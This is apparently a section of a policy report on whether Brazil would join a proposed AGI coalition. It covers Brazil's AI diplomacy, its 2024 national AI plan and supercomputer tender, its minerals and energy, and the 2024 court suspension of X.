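Brazilian campaigners had wanted more. Three days before the ministers met, four of the G20's official engagement groups, representing civil society, labor, think tanks and women, launched a joint statement, the *São Luís Declaration* (T20 Brasil, 2024). In the text (G20 engagement groups, 2024), they asked for large investments in clean energy and for new frameworks on infrastructure, decent work and education suited to the Global South. They also drew attention to how much power and water AI might consume. IEU Monitoring (2024) describes a declaration, apparently the same one, that endorsed a UN scientific panel on AI located in a country of the Global South. The Rio paragraphs on AI include neither the panel nor the concern about power and water. These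 demands came from campaigners, not the government, so they are only a rough guide to what the bargaining removed. Ambassador Mazza, a Brazilian negotiator, told G20 Brazil before the Maceió meeting that the remaining differences were mostly over details.

South Africa set up an AI task force in 2025, as the G20 leaders in Rio had expected. The United States then boycotted that year's summit in Johannesburg, took over the presidency for 2026 and refused to invite South Africa. This broke the succession of presidencies that Brazil had counted on to carry the agenda forward. Brazil got most of its themes into the texts, but I doubt any government will change its AI policy because of them.

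### New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the global AI summits held in the Global South, and it looked like Brazil's best opportunity. Lula attended, and Dias reports that the two governments agreed to cooperate on critical minerals and set a target of $20 billion in trade over five years. They also signed a digital partnership that covers public digital infrastructure and large language models. Lula said the two countries would strengthen the Global South so that the world would never return to a cold war between two powers.

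India has most of the features that Brazil looks for in a partner, but unlike Brazil, it signed the Pax Silica declaration at the same summit. Rafael Zanatta, a director of the Brazilian digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that Narendra Modi's government had spent a year on an industrial policy for minerals, chips and data centers that fit what Washington wanted.

The summit's closing text, the New Delhi Declaration, mentions neither multilateralism nor the United Nations, both of which Lula had come to defend. Its signatories called for "further international cooperation and multistakeholder engagement." Lula endorsed the declaration, though he was reluctant to sign, according to a CircleID report that Dias cites. James Görgen, a Brazilian public-policy specialist, wrote in CircleID that this model would lead to deals between big technology companies and major states, leaving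 the Global South as a consumer and a supplier of data.

This episode is awkward for the government's position because Brazil failed to get its wording adopted even though it was included, the host was a friend and fellow BRICS member, and the forum was about as broad as any in AI diplomacy. An open forum gives every state a seat without giving any of them much influence over the text, and the easiest way to collect signatures is to drop whatever a powerful signatory dislikes.

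In *From Participation to Agenda-Setting*, Data Privacy Brasil instead objects to being present without shaping the agenda. The group repeats a campaigner's remark that an invitation to the living-room photo is worthless if others decide things in the kitchen. It wants more openness, with early consultation and a public record of which proposals the organizers rejected and why. It points to NetMundial, a conference on internet governance that Brazil hosted in 2014 and 2024, where companies, engineers and campaigners took part alongside governments. Lula's demand for "intergovernmental" governance therefore departs from Brazil's own best-known model of digital governance, which is multistakeholder.

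Lula's conduct in New Delhi was also less combative than his speech. After the speech, he met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, to discuss attracting data centers, and the two promised to deepen their partnership. According to a 2025 study cited by Dias, Brazil's public sector spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years.

### The UN panel and dialogue

Brazil's preference has come closest to taking institutional form at the UN. In July 2025, BRICS leaders meeting under Brazil's presidency called on the UN to take the lead on global AI rules. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, no more than two of them from any one country, who assess the research and publish an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other participants, and the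 UN scheduled its first meeting for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

Brazil can fairly count this as progress, since every UN member can attend the dialogue and the panel cannot become an American or Chinese body. But neither has any power over companies or governments. The General Assembly limited both to non-military uses of AI and asked the panel for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Such a body could warn that a training run was dangerous, but it could not stop the run, inspect the data center or hold a fragment of the weights.

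The United States opposes a larger UN role in governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. As long as that holds, a choice between a UN regime and an allied coalition is partly hypothetical, because the country with the strongest AI companies rejects the UN regime. Lula's government could reply that Washington has not offered anyone an AGI coalition either, while a UN panel already exists.

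An allied coalition might be able to work with the UN's AI governance efforts. Its project could submit safety reports to the UN panel or answer questions at the UN dialogue without giving either a veto. This would place little burden on the members, and a government like Lula's could cite it at home when defending its membership.

### Brazilians who want something else

Lula's position is the government's, but a large part of the country would prefer a different one. The sharpest alternative comes from the Bolsonaro camp. As president from 2019 to 2022, Jair Bolsonaro pulled Brazil out of the UN migration pact, and his foreign minister, Ernesto Araújo, treated "globalism" as a threat to national sovereignty. Critics Ferreira and Abdal describe the period as isolating and as a break with Brazilian diplomatic tradition.

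In 2019 Bolsonaro agreed that Brazil would forgo the special treatment given to developing countries in future World Trade Organization negotiations. In return, Donald Trump agreed to support Brazil's bid to join the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies. Brazil opened accession talks only in 2022 and has not completed them. A supporter of joining the AGI coalition could cite this as proof that some Brazilian governments will make concessions to enter a Western club, while an opponent could cite it as proof that Brazil would have to make the concessions first and might still not be admitted.

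Many business leaders want good, non-ideological relations with Washington. When the United States imposed tariffs in 2025, the National Confederation of Industry urged the government to negotiate and took more than a hundred executives to Washington to lobby. But Brazilian businesses also sell to China, and the big telecoms companies had fought to keep Huawei.

Larissa Wachholz, a former adviser to Brazil's agriculture minister and now a senior fellow at the think tank CEBRI, represents a pragmatic middle position. At the conference where Amorim spoke, she argued that Brazil's investment rules should not change with the origin of the capital, and that Americans and Europeans who worry about Chinese money in Brazil are welcome to invest too. Lula had taken nearly the same position with Trump in May, when he offered Brazil's rare-earth deposits to any investor willing to refine on Brazilian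 soil.

Other critics think the government leans too little toward China. The sociologist Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira favors a closer alliance with Beijing but insists that Brazil also needs its own strategy and infrastructure. These camps disagree about whom to trust, but Stuenkel found that hardly anyone in them wants to break with either power.

### What the October election settled

*Diferença de votos de Lula sobre Flávio dificulta anular eleição* (Ramalho 2026) reports that Lula won the runoff on 25 October 2026 by 4.4 million votes and explains that anyone seeking to annul the result would have to show harm larger than that margin. Three weeks earlier, Lula had trailed Flávio Bolsonaro in the first round by about 45 percent to 47.

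Bolsonaro dropped his call for annulment the day after the vote and turned to lawsuits that could seek to remove Lula from office over alleged electoral offenses (Vilanova, 2026, *Flávio Bolsonaro desiste de pedir anulação da eleição*). On 29 October Lula's coalition was still rebutting accusations of fraud (Feitosa, 2026, *Coligação de Lula rejeita contestação eleitoral de Flávio Bolsonaro*). Such lawsuits can take years. A case against the ticket that won in 2014 ended only in 2017, when the electoral court acquitted it by four votes to three. Lula is due to begin his new term on 5 January 2027.

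The result makes it likely that the presidency will keep its current position on AI until the end of 2030. In his victory speech, Lula said that Brazil was nobody's backyard, according to Xinhua. He also told supporters that he did not want to depend on Chinese or American AI and wanted a Brazilian one, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported in *Бразилия разработает свой ИИ, заявил Лула да Силва* (2026). The vote was hardly a mandate for these positions, since voters had many other reasons to choose between the two men, and nearly half chose the candidate friendlier to Trump.

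Congress, however, leans right. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL) will hold 29 of the 81 Senate seats from February, or 36 percent, the largest share any party has had at the start of a legislature since the 1988 constitution (Senado Federal, *Como o tamanho das bancadas dá o ritmo do Senado*, 2026). Lula's Workers' Party will have ten (Senado Federal, *Senado renova 41 das 54 vagas, bate recorde de mulheres*, 2026). In the lower house, the PL won 121 of 513 seats (Cruz, *Brazil's Congress*, 2026). The left-wing outlet Brasil de Fato counts at least 50 senators on the right (*Domínio da direita no Senado*, 2026), but that figure depends on how one classifies the self-described centrist parties, many of which bargain with whoever is president. *Lula Faces a Hostile Congress* (Morales, 2026) also concludes that the right holds more seats.

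This division matters because the president negotiates and signs treaties, but Congress must approve any that impose serious commitments on the country. Approval takes a simple majority in each house. Lula can therefore keep Brazil out of an American-led coalition by not signing, whatever Congress thinks. Congress can refuse to approve a treaty he does sign, which could include the one founding WAICO. Over the next four years, Brazil will most likely make few binding commitments to either side.

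A president can generally sign a non-binding declaration like Pax Silica's without asking Congress. The constitution bars Lula from running again in 2030, so a successor with Flávio Bolsonaro's views could sign on his first day in office, in January 2031. A coalition that wanted Brazil's lasting consent would need a treaty that both Lula's camp and the PL could accept.

### The terms Brazil would probably demand

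No Brazilian official has published conditions for joining an AGI coalition, so the following is an inference from what Brazil has asked for elsewhere.

Brazil would want to help write the rules. Its caution about Belt and Road and its decision to become a founder of WAICO are both consistent with this. Under Forethought's plan, Brazil would join after nine other governments had settled the voting shares and safeguards, which is close to the worst case from its point of view. If the founders consulted Brazil while they were still drafting, that could matter more to it than a larger share of equity, and it might accept fewer votes.

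Brazil's government would also insist on keeping its Chinese partners. If China refused Forethought's terms and lost its AI trade with the members, Brazil would probably have to choose between the coalition and Chinese AI, including the equipment its networks already use. Lula would almost certainly refuse. A right-wing president might well hesitate too.

Brazil would ask for computing power, training and a share in the research on its own soil. The ministers in Maceió endorsed this only on a voluntary basis, but a coalition could offer it as a contractual right. Lula's condition that investors refine rare earths in Brazil shows the kind of exchange he has in mind. Of Brazil's likely demands, this one has the broadest support at home, because business, the left and the nationalist right can all see some benefit in it.

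The government would want freedom to regulate AI and platforms under Brazilian law. That demand would be harder to settle with the present US administration than with most of the other proposed members. A Bolsonaro government would probably drop the demand.

Finally, Lula would need some link to the UN and some way for other developing countries to join. Forethought's plan partly meets these needs, since it is open to any government that can pay. It also gives companies no votes, which should please Lula, who distrusts billionaires. But poor countries could not afford many shares, and Brazil would look foolish if, after years of demanding a seat for everyone, it took one that Mozambique could not buy. Reserving some votes for countries that cannot pay would help Lula defend signing, and would take nothing from the United States if those votes came from the pool already set aside for later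 members.

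## Brazil's 2024 AI plan and what the country could contribute

Computing power and training in Brazil have the widest domestic support among the terms the country would probably demand from a coalition. The Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), the national AI plan for 2024 to 2028, sets out how much of both the government hopes to get without a coalition.

### What is in the plan

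The science ministry drafted the PBIA for the National Council of Science and Technology, which advises the president, and presented it to the council on 29 July 2024 as "AI for the Good of All". The drafting was fairly open. SETAD's *PD&I no contexto do PBIA e Ações em curso para fortalecer IA* (2024), slides from the ministry's digital secretariat, lists six workshops with 300 participants, contributions from 117 public, private and civil-society institutions, and more than 300 written proposals from council members.

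The budget is R$23.03 billion, or about $4 billion. Of this, R$435 million goes to 31 short-term projects in fields such as health, farming and education. The rest covers 54 longer-term actions in five areas:

- Infrastructure and development of AI, R$5.79 billion. This includes the supercomputer, research centers, chip research and language models in Portuguese.
- Training, R$1.15 billion, for scholarships, degree courses and placements in companies.
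- Public services, R$1.76 billion, mostly for national data infrastructure, including a "sovereign cloud" to hold government data.
- Business innovation, R$13.79 billion, for companies that develop or adopt AI, and for data centers.
- Regulation and governance, R$103 million, for an AI observatory, a center for algorithmic transparency and guides to responsible use.

In April 2025 the government published a list on gov.br of the plan's actions and the funding for each. The plan allocates R$1.8 billion to the supercomputer, R$1.1 billion to the Portuguese-language models and R$1 billion to the sovereign cloud. No action on the list concerns AGI. The plan allocates R$24 million, or 0.1 percent of the total, to taking part in international debates about AI.

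### How much of the money is new

Data Center Dynamics' *Brazil's National Scientific Computing Lab begins upgrade of Santos Dumont supercomputer* calls the PBIA a government-funded plan. That is only loosely true, as the ministry's own breakdown shows:

| Source of money | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credit from Finep, the development bank BNDES and others | 12.72 | 55% |
| Grants from the national research fund (FNDCT) | 5.57 | 24% |
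| Ordinary federal budget | 2.90 | 13% |
| Private companies | 1.06 | 5% |
| State-owned companies | 0.43 | 2% |
| Other | 0.36 | 2% |

More than half of the plan's funding is lending. Companies must repay what they borrow from Finep, the state agency that finances innovation, so the cost to the public is the interest subsidy and any loans that go bad. Business innovation receives 60 percent of the plan's funding. One action within it, which supports AI for the government's industrial policy goals, receives R$9.1 billion, none of it as grants from the research fund.

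Grants and the ordinary budget together come to R$8.47 billion, or 37 percent of the PBIA's total. That is about R$1.7 billion (roughly $300 million) a year over five years, but it overstates the new money. SETAD marks the R$2.90 billion from the ordinary budget as a projection that the government must confirm every year. The research fund is decades old, and some of its AI grants are part of existing programs for laboratories, talent and climate. A good part of the PBIA therefore redirects existing research money to AI.

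Cheap loans that get AI into Brazilian factories and hospitals might well do more for the economy than a supercomputer would. But a coalition estimating what Brazil could pay toward a joint project should use the $300 million a year rather than the $4 billion.

### Two years of results

By August 2025 the government had delivered or begun 31 percent of the plan's actions and meant to launch another 48 percent before the end of the year, according to *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a presentation by Valadares, the ministry's director for digital science and innovation. Counting actions is a generous measure of progress, because a R$500,000 set of guides counts as much as a R$1.8 billion supercomputer.

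Finep and its partners had already lent R$5.7 billion to 787 AI projects, 45 percent of the credit planned for the whole period. Valadares itemizes only about R$250 million in grants for research and public services. Some of the lending would probably have happened without the plan. In 2022, before it existed, 101 companies that benefit from Brazil's tax law for information technology spent R$965 million on projects that used AI in some form.

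Valadares counts the November 2024 upgrade of Santos Dumont, the national research supercomputer, as one of the main items delivered. The upgrade raised it to 107th place on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers. But the laboratory announced the $19.4 million contract with Eviden, a French supplier, in April 2024, three months before the council received the PBIA.

Progress on smaller targets has been mixed. The research council funded seven AI institutes against a target of four, though Valadares lists eight in a Senate copy of the slides. The government had trained 12,000 of a planned 115,000 civil servants.

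Lula announced the largest package so far on 20 August 2026, about six weeks before the first round of the election. Its two largest parts are a R$959 million supercomputer planned for Macaíba, near Natal in the northeast, and a computing center in Rio de Janeiro, which the national research network will build with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026) puts the center's public cost at R$1.276 billion over five years. Together the two projects come to about R$2.2 billion, but press totals vary with what they include. *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) gives R$2.5 billion.

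The package also covers work on RISC-V chips, which use an open design standard that no company owns. The ministry expects this work to take 10 to 15 years. Two smaller items are a "Brazilian cloud" for storing data, still at the planning stage, and the algorithmic transparency center from the original plan, according to *Lula anuncia supercomputador no RN e nova fase do plano brasileiro* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil.

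### From the top five to no minimum

In 2024 the ministry promised one of the five most powerful supercomputers in the world, but by August 2026 the science minister, Luciana Santos, was promising one of the ten most powerful. The *Termo de Referência* (2026) from FACC, the foundation buying the machine for the national computing laboratory, contains neither promise and sets no minimum speed. Bidders run standard tests of training and using language models, and their results are measured against the best one. The budget is a little over half of the R$1.8 billion in the plan, and the machine may draw no more than 3 megawatts.

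Vilela's report for Agência Brasil gave an expected speed of 7,200 petaflops, or 7.2 × 10^18 operations per second, against 27 petaflops for Santos Dumont. It did not state the precision of the arithmetic. AI chips run several times faster with low-precision numbers than with the 64-bit numbers that scientific rankings use. El Capitan, the American machine that led the TOP500 in 2025, managed about 1,800 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic on roughly 30 megawatts. A Brazilian machine could not do four times as much on a tenth of the power, so the 7,200 must refer to low-precision AI arithmetic. The Santos Dumont figure probably does not, in which case the increase is smaller than the two figures suggest.

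A place in the top ten seems out of reach if private machines count. TechRadar's *Oracle claims to have the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud* reports a peak of 16 zettaflops across 800,000 Nvidia chips, about 2,200 times the Brazilian figure. The claim is more plausible among publicly funded machines but still doubtful, since Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has an advertised low-precision performance of 21,000 petaflops.

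The supercomputer would still be the largest public AI machine Brazil has had, if it arrives. The laboratory set up its committee on technical requirements only in September 2025, fourteen months after the plan (LNCC, 2025). FACC's directors signed the bidding terms the day before Lula's announcement. In October they moved the opening of bids from the 8th to 4 November, after the runoff. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, found no evidence of an electoral motive but many changes to the rules. Price fell from 30 percent of the score to 10, and production in Brazil now counts for 20 percent, with no clear formula for awarding those points.

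On 29 October FACC suspended the purchase to consolidate the documents. Once it republishes them, it must give bidders another 35 working days, so the choice of supplier will probably slip into 2027. Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, points out that the supplier may then take up to 520 days to deliver, which means 2028 or even 2029. The plan runs from 2024 to 2028, so its flagship could start operating after the plan has ended.

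Lula's re-election at least removed the risk that a new government would cancel the purchase. But the Rio center should start operating in July 2027, so because of the delay, Brazil's first large public AI system may well be the one with Huawei and iFlytek, both of which the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2019.

### How far Brazil is from 10^27

Forethought's plan for an AGI project would require permission for any training run above 10^27 operations. A machine that sustained 10^18 operations per second would take about 32 years (10^9 seconds) to reach that threshold.

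The advertised Brazilian machine is 7.2 times faster and would reach the limit in 4.4 years at full speed. No machine trains at full speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. FACC wants bidders to estimate and then demonstrate the share of peak speed they achieve, but sets no minimum. At 40 percent of peak speed, a reasonable guess for a well-run system, the machine would take 11 years to reach the limit.

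| Size of training run | 10^18 per second, sustained | 7.2 × 10^18, full speed | 7.2 × 10^18, at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 (about GPT-4, by outside estimates) | 231 days | 32 days | 80 days |
| 10^26 | 3.2 years | 161 days | 1.1 years |
| 10^27 | 32 years | 4.4 years | 11 years |

These times assume that nobody else uses the machine, although the government has promised it to universities, companies and public agencies. They would be longer if the 7,200 petaflops figure is for lower-precision arithmetic than training needs. The supplier's guarantee lasts five years, so even the 4.4-year run would spend most of that period on one model. Nobody has published the speed of the Rio center. If it matched the Macaíba machine and the two could work as one, the times would halve.

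Brazil would need about forty Macaíba machines to cross the limit in a hundred-day run. At the tender price, they would cost R$38 billion, well over the entire PBIA budget.

So a promise to stay under 10^27 would rule out almost no models that Brazil would otherwise train this decade. It could still train a model on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, in under three months. Better training methods also keep letting developers do more with the same amount of computing, which makes a fixed limit less of a burden over time. A coalition might respond by lowering the limit, and Brazil would want a say in that.

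By accepting the limit, Brazil would give up the option of exceeding it in the 2030s, when chips will be cheaper. Many of its diplomats would object to that on principle, as their predecessors did to the nuclear treaty. The limit would also apply to foreign-built data centers in Brazil, which could reach it much sooner than the government could. In December 2025 TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance trains its own AI models in China, announced a data center in the northeastern state of Ceará with a budget of more than R$200 billion, almost nine times that of the PBIA.

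Inspecting the machine might be the most sensitive issue. FACC forbids the supplier to send out any data about users or their work without explicit authorization, and no one may update the machine remotely without the buyer's consent. Brazil could authorize a coalition's inspectors under these terms, but it wrote them to keep foreigners from seeing what the machine does.

### Minerals

Brazil's computing power would add nothing noticeable to an AGI project. Its ore is a better offer, and Washington already wants it.

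Brazil holds roughly a fifth of the world's known rare-earth reserves, but it has little control over supply because it mines less than one percent of annual output and China does about 90 percent of the refining. In 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths, which showed other countries how few alternatives they had. A coalition trying to reduce its dependence on China would value a friendly country with large deposits. Advanced chips contain very little rare-earth metal, so the deposits would matter more for the magnets in motors, robots, hard drives and weapons.

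Serra Verde, a mine in the state of Goiás, is the most advanced case. It produces neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, the four rare earths used in strong permanent magnets, and hardly any other mine outside Asia produces all four commercially. It first sold to China, because almost nobody else could separate the metals. In 2025 the US government's development-finance agency approved a $465 million loan for it. The Pentagon's investment in Goiás and the contract for ore from Minas Gerais, both from late 2026, also secure supply one project at a time.

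Washington can continue this way without the broader agreement it says Brazil ignored, at least until the ministries finish the rules for September's minerals law. Each long-term contract companies sign before then leaves Brazil less ore to bargain with.

Lula requires investors to refine minerals in Brazil, so a coalition could probably achieve more by funding a separation plant than by offering a seat on a board. It should not expect the priority access that Washington reportedly requested in 2025, which any left-wing Brazilian government would find hard to defend.

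### Electricity and data centers

Low-carbon electricity is a stronger asset because it is hard to export. A one-gigawatt data center, about the size of the largest AI sites, uses close to 9 terawatt-hours a year if it runs constantly. Brazil generates more than 700, so one such site would need a little over one percent of the country's output. In the northeast, the grid operator often orders wind and solar farms to cut output because transmission lines cannot carry all of it. Large users nearby could absorb some of that power.

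The government gave abundant renewable energy as one reason for putting the supercomputer in Rio Grande do Norte, the leading state for wind power, although the machine would need only 3 megawatts. The PBIA allots R$2.3 billion to developing national data centers, none of it in research-fund grants, and Valadares mentions a R$2 billion call from BNDES. The planned sum, around $400 million, would pay for about one percent of a gigawatt AI site, which costs tens of billions of dollars with its chips. Brazil would be offering land and power, and others would have to provide nearly all the capital.

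The United Arab Emirates also offers energy, and it has become a close AI partner of the United States. It has enormous sovereign funds to invest in the projects, and it agreed to American conditions on guarding the technology. Brazil could match the energy and perhaps accept similar conditions, but it couldn't invest as much money.

### Researchers, language and customers

Valadares lists 808 AI research projects that the national research council supported with R$125 million. The average of about R$155,000 each supports students and modest experiments. The plan's training targets are much larger. They include company placements for 20,000 people a year, of whom 15,000 would learn to use AI tools and only 5,000 would learn to develop AI. A separate target is 50 chip designers by 2028.

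The plan's largest talent-related sum is R$600 million for keeping people in the country. Officials evidently expect good researchers to leave, and American and European laboratories can already hire Brazilians individually, so a coalition would gain little extra talent by admitting Brazil. But Brazil would benefit greatly if the coalition placed a research center there, because its best people could then work on advanced AI without emigrating.

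The project could also get most Portuguese text without asking Brazil, and leading models already write good Portuguese learned from the public internet. But Brazil can withhold or share its public records, such as those of a national health system that serves most of the population. The PBIA puts more than R$1 billion into organizing government data. These records could be valuable for medical research, but handing them over to a project in which the United States held most of the votes would be politically delicate.

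The government's own language models are at an early stage. The R$1.1 billion in the plan covers models in Portuguese, and the partnership with Huawei and iFlytek includes a national language model. Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company, made its first Sabiá models in 2023 by further training existing open models, including Meta's LLaMA, on Portuguese text. A national model built this way would be cheap and useful, and would take far fewer than 10^27 operations, so Brazil would not need frontier-scale computing. But it would depend on a foreign company continuing to publish its model weights, and the best open models are now Chinese.

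Brazil matters more as a market. OpenAI said in 2025 that the country was among its top three by weekly users. If a coalition shut uncooperative countries out of AI trade, as Forethought proposes, and Brazil were one of them, the coalition would lose many customers to Chinese companies. But Brazil produces only about 2 percent of the world's income, so its absence would be a nuisance but would not threaten the project's finances.

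Brazil also has one large corporate user of computing that AI plans rarely mention. Petrobras Agency's *Petrobras puts the Harpia supercomputer into operation* (2025) gives a price of R$435 million for Harpia, which the state-controlled oil company uses mainly to look for oil and develop fields. Petrobras finished buying Harpia while the ministry was still deciding what to order, and it also contributed to the Santos Dumont upgrade. If Brazil wanted to bring a partner with money and technical staff to a joint project, Petrobras would be more plausible than the ministry.

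### Autonomy or partnership

SETAD lists both technological sovereignty and international cooperation among the ten premises of the PBIA. The purchasing documents make it fairly clear how the two fit together. Brazil will buy from foreign suppliers, but it wants to be able to replace them.

FACC accepts foreign chips, and Brazil has no realistic alternative. It disqualifies any supplier whose system cannot export trained models to run on another company's hardware, citing the needs of public agencies and the armed forces. It requires permanent licenses for the essential software and 1,200 hours a year of mentoring by the supplier's senior researchers. It would also like the designs of the supplier's previous two generations of servers, so that Brazilians could later combine chips from different makers.

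By August 2025 Brazil's government had agreements on AI hardware or shared infrastructure with Spain, Portugal and Chile, and was negotiating with China and India. Microsoft and Google were helping with training courses. The chip research involves Barcelona, and the Rio center involves Huawei. None of these arrangements is with the US government.

Brazil will gain much less autonomy than the plan's language suggests. Queiroz notes that points for local production reward assembly in Brazil, while foreign companies would still design and control the processors. He also found that the revised terms let the supplier provide temporary computing power through a cloud service and do not clearly require it to be in Brazil. Developers might therefore begin work on a sovereign model in a data center owned by someone else.

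Brazil's plan does not seriously attempt self-sufficiency, so a coalition would not have to persuade the country to give it up. It could offer guaranteed access to advanced chips, which would be valuable to a government that has failed to buy one machine in two years. The Biden administration's short-lived export rule of January 2025 would have capped Brazil's imports of such chips, while exempting all nine of Forethought's proposed founders. Control would be harder to negotiate, because the kill switches in Forethought's design would fit poorly with Brazil's terms for its own machine, which bar outsiders from making changes that Brazil has not approved.

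## The 2024 suspension of X and Brazil's idea of digital sovereignty

Brazil's terms for its own supercomputer reflect a broader position that anyone running a digital service in Brazil must answer to Brazilian law. Officials call this digital sovereignty, a term that also covers avoiding dependence on foreign infrastructure, which is the AI plan's main focus. The legal side had its hardest test in 2024, when a Supreme Court justice suspended X, formerly Twitter, in Brazil for 39 days. An AGI project with users, data or machines in Brazil would be subject to the same courts.

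### How the dispute began

The case started as a police matter. A decision by the Supremo Tribunal Federal, Brazil's Supreme Court, sets out the allegations, and X later published an English version. The federal police reported that Allan dos Santos, a pro-Bolsonaro commentator living in the United States, had announced a campaign in March 2024 to expose officers working on cases overseen by Justice Alexandre de Moraes. Others joined in, posting photographs of one officer with his wife and young son. Somebody hung a stuffed monkey from his car, and Marcos do Val, a sitting senator, published the officer's picture under the word "wanted".

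On 7 August 2024 Moraes ordered X to block the accounts of nine people, including do Val and a teenager, within two hours or be fined R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day. According to the vote Moraes (2024) later submitted to his colleagues, X received the order by email on 12 August and did not obey it. A court officer tried to serve papers on the company's legal representative but learned that the representative no longer had the job. On 16 August Moraes gave X's lawyers another 24 hours and threatened the new administrator, Rachel Villa Nova, with arrest and a personal fine of R$20,000 a day.

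The next day X published the sealed order and announced that it was closing its Brazilian office to protect its staff. The service kept running. Moraes treated the announcement as a confession that the company meant to keep disobeying. He pointed out that Google and Meta had also received blocking orders and had carried them out on time.

### Thirty-nine days without X

X's Brazilian accounts held too little to cover the growing fines. On 24 August Moraes ruled that X and the satellite-internet company Starlink formed a "de facto economic group" under Elon Musk, which made Starlink liable for X's debts. He also froze Starlink's money in Brazil. Congresso em Foco reported that Starlink had contracts with the Brazilian armed forces and electoral courts.

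On 28 August the court summoned Musk, in a post on X, to name a legal representative within 24 hours. Nobody answered, and on 30 August Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil until it blocked the accounts, paid the fines and named a representative. He also set a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who reached X through a VPN (a service that hides a user's location). He told Apple and Google to remove X and several VPN apps from their stores, but withdrew that instruction the same day to spare other companies disruption that might prove unnecessary.

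A panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously confirmed the suspension on 2 September. Brasil de Fato reports that Justice Flávio Dino said wealth gives nobody immunity from the courts. Justice Luiz Fux agreed to the suspension but did not want the VPN fine to apply to people outside the case unless they used X for unlawful speech. The panel did not discuss the freeze on Starlink's accounts, according to Fortune (2024), and Justice Cristiano Zanin rejected the company's appeal separately.

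Starlink had informally told Anatel, the telecoms regulator, that it would not block X, but *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil* (Carvalho, 2024) reported that it soon gave way. On 11 September, Moraes ordered the transfer of R$18.35 million from X's and Starlink's accounts to the treasury. *Brazil top court lifts Starlink, X bank account freeze* (Reuters, 2024) reported that he lifted the freeze because the transfer covered the fines X owed at that point.

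X reappeared for some users on 18 September, after it began routing traffic through the network company Cloudflare. Anatel called this a deliberate evasion of the order, according to La Página's *La Agencia de Telecomunicaciones de Brasil dijo que X incumplió la orden*. Moraes fined X R$10 million for the two days it was accessible.

By the end of September, X had blocked the accounts and reappointed Villa Nova, the lawyer Moraes had threatened with arrest. It still owed the later fines and sent the money to the wrong bank account, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, two days after the first round of Brazil's municipal elections.

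Agência Brasil's *Justice Moraes orders unblocking of social network X in Brazil* (2024) puts X's fines at R$28.6 million, or about $5.2 million. That includes the R$18.35 million already seized and R$10 million for X's brief return. The remaining R$300,000 was for leaving the company without a representative, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024).

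### The law behind the order

Moraes relied mainly on the Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 statute. Article 11 applies Brazilian law to the collection, storage or processing of personal data if at least one of those steps takes place in Brazil. Article 12 allows companies that break certain rules to be temporarily suspended. He also cited the Civil Code, which requires a foreign company operating in Brazil to keep a representative there who can receive lawsuits. Without one, people would have to pursue claims against the company abroad.

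Article 12 is the weak point in the legal case for the suspension, because its penalties are for breaking the rules on records and personal data, whereas X had refused to block accounts. Article 19, which covers user content, provided only that a platform would owe damages if it ignored a court order to remove something. Supporters of the suspension can answer that the statute leaves other sanctions available and that courts need some way to enforce their orders. A careful foreign lawyer could also have foreseen the risk. Lower-court judges used the same statute to block WhatsApp in 2015 and 2016, and Moraes ordered the suspension of Telegram in 2022, then withdrew the order within days when the company complied.

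Moraes's reasoning included the fear that extremists would use X and AI to secretly steer voters before the municipal elections. To support this, he quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom: "superintelligence is a threat worth taking seriously". Bostrom was writing about machines far more capable than people, so the quotation has little to do with the case, but it shows that at least one powerful Brazilian judge already thinks courts must control advanced AI.

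### A law enforced or a judge unchecked

Citino (2024), in *Libertà di espressione o “libertà di aggressione”?*, describes two interpretations of the affair. Supporters of the court believe that a democracy enforced its law against a rich foreign company, which eventually obeyed. The evidence for this view is fairly good. The prosecutor general backed the suspension and later supported lifting it, and it ended once X met conditions that Moraes had announced at the start. Musk had also complied with blocking requests in other countries, including Turkey. The Conselho de Comunicação Social, an advisory council to Congress, defended the order as a matter of sovereignty.

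Critics focus on the powers held by one man, Moraes. He received the case without a random draw because he was already handling a related one, and the officers whom the campaign targeted worked on his investigations. He issued the account blocks under seal, gave X two hours to obey, threatened its lawyer with arrest, and set a fine for ordinary people who were not parties to the case. *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 1.188 Distrito Federal* (Nunes Marques, 2024) describes a challenge by the conservative Novo party to the whole suspension. Brazil's bar association challenged part of the order in a separate case, *ADPF 1190 / DF* (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2024). *Notas Taquigráficas* (Senado Federal, 2024) records a Senate hearing on the economic effects, at which the chair, Sergio Moro, put the number of X users in Brazil at 22 million.

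A less noticed ruling may matter more to a foreign partner. On 16 August the panel had unanimously rejected an appeal by X in a parallel case, on the ground that the account holders had standing to contest the blocking of their accounts but the company did not. A project that received an order about one of its users in Brazil might also have no standing to contest it.

The process was harsh for X but not very surprising. Each refusal led to a larger penalty, usually with a deadline, and Google and Meta avoided all of it by obeying. Starlink's owners and VPN users had better reason to be surprised, because they had disobeyed nothing and the judge's orders affected them because of their connection to X. A coalition of governments and companies has many such connections, so an order against one member could affect others.

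Moraes used the same method again in February 2025, when he suspended Rumble, an American video platform, for failing to name a representative in Brazil. Rumble and Donald Trump's media company had already sued him in a federal court in Florida.

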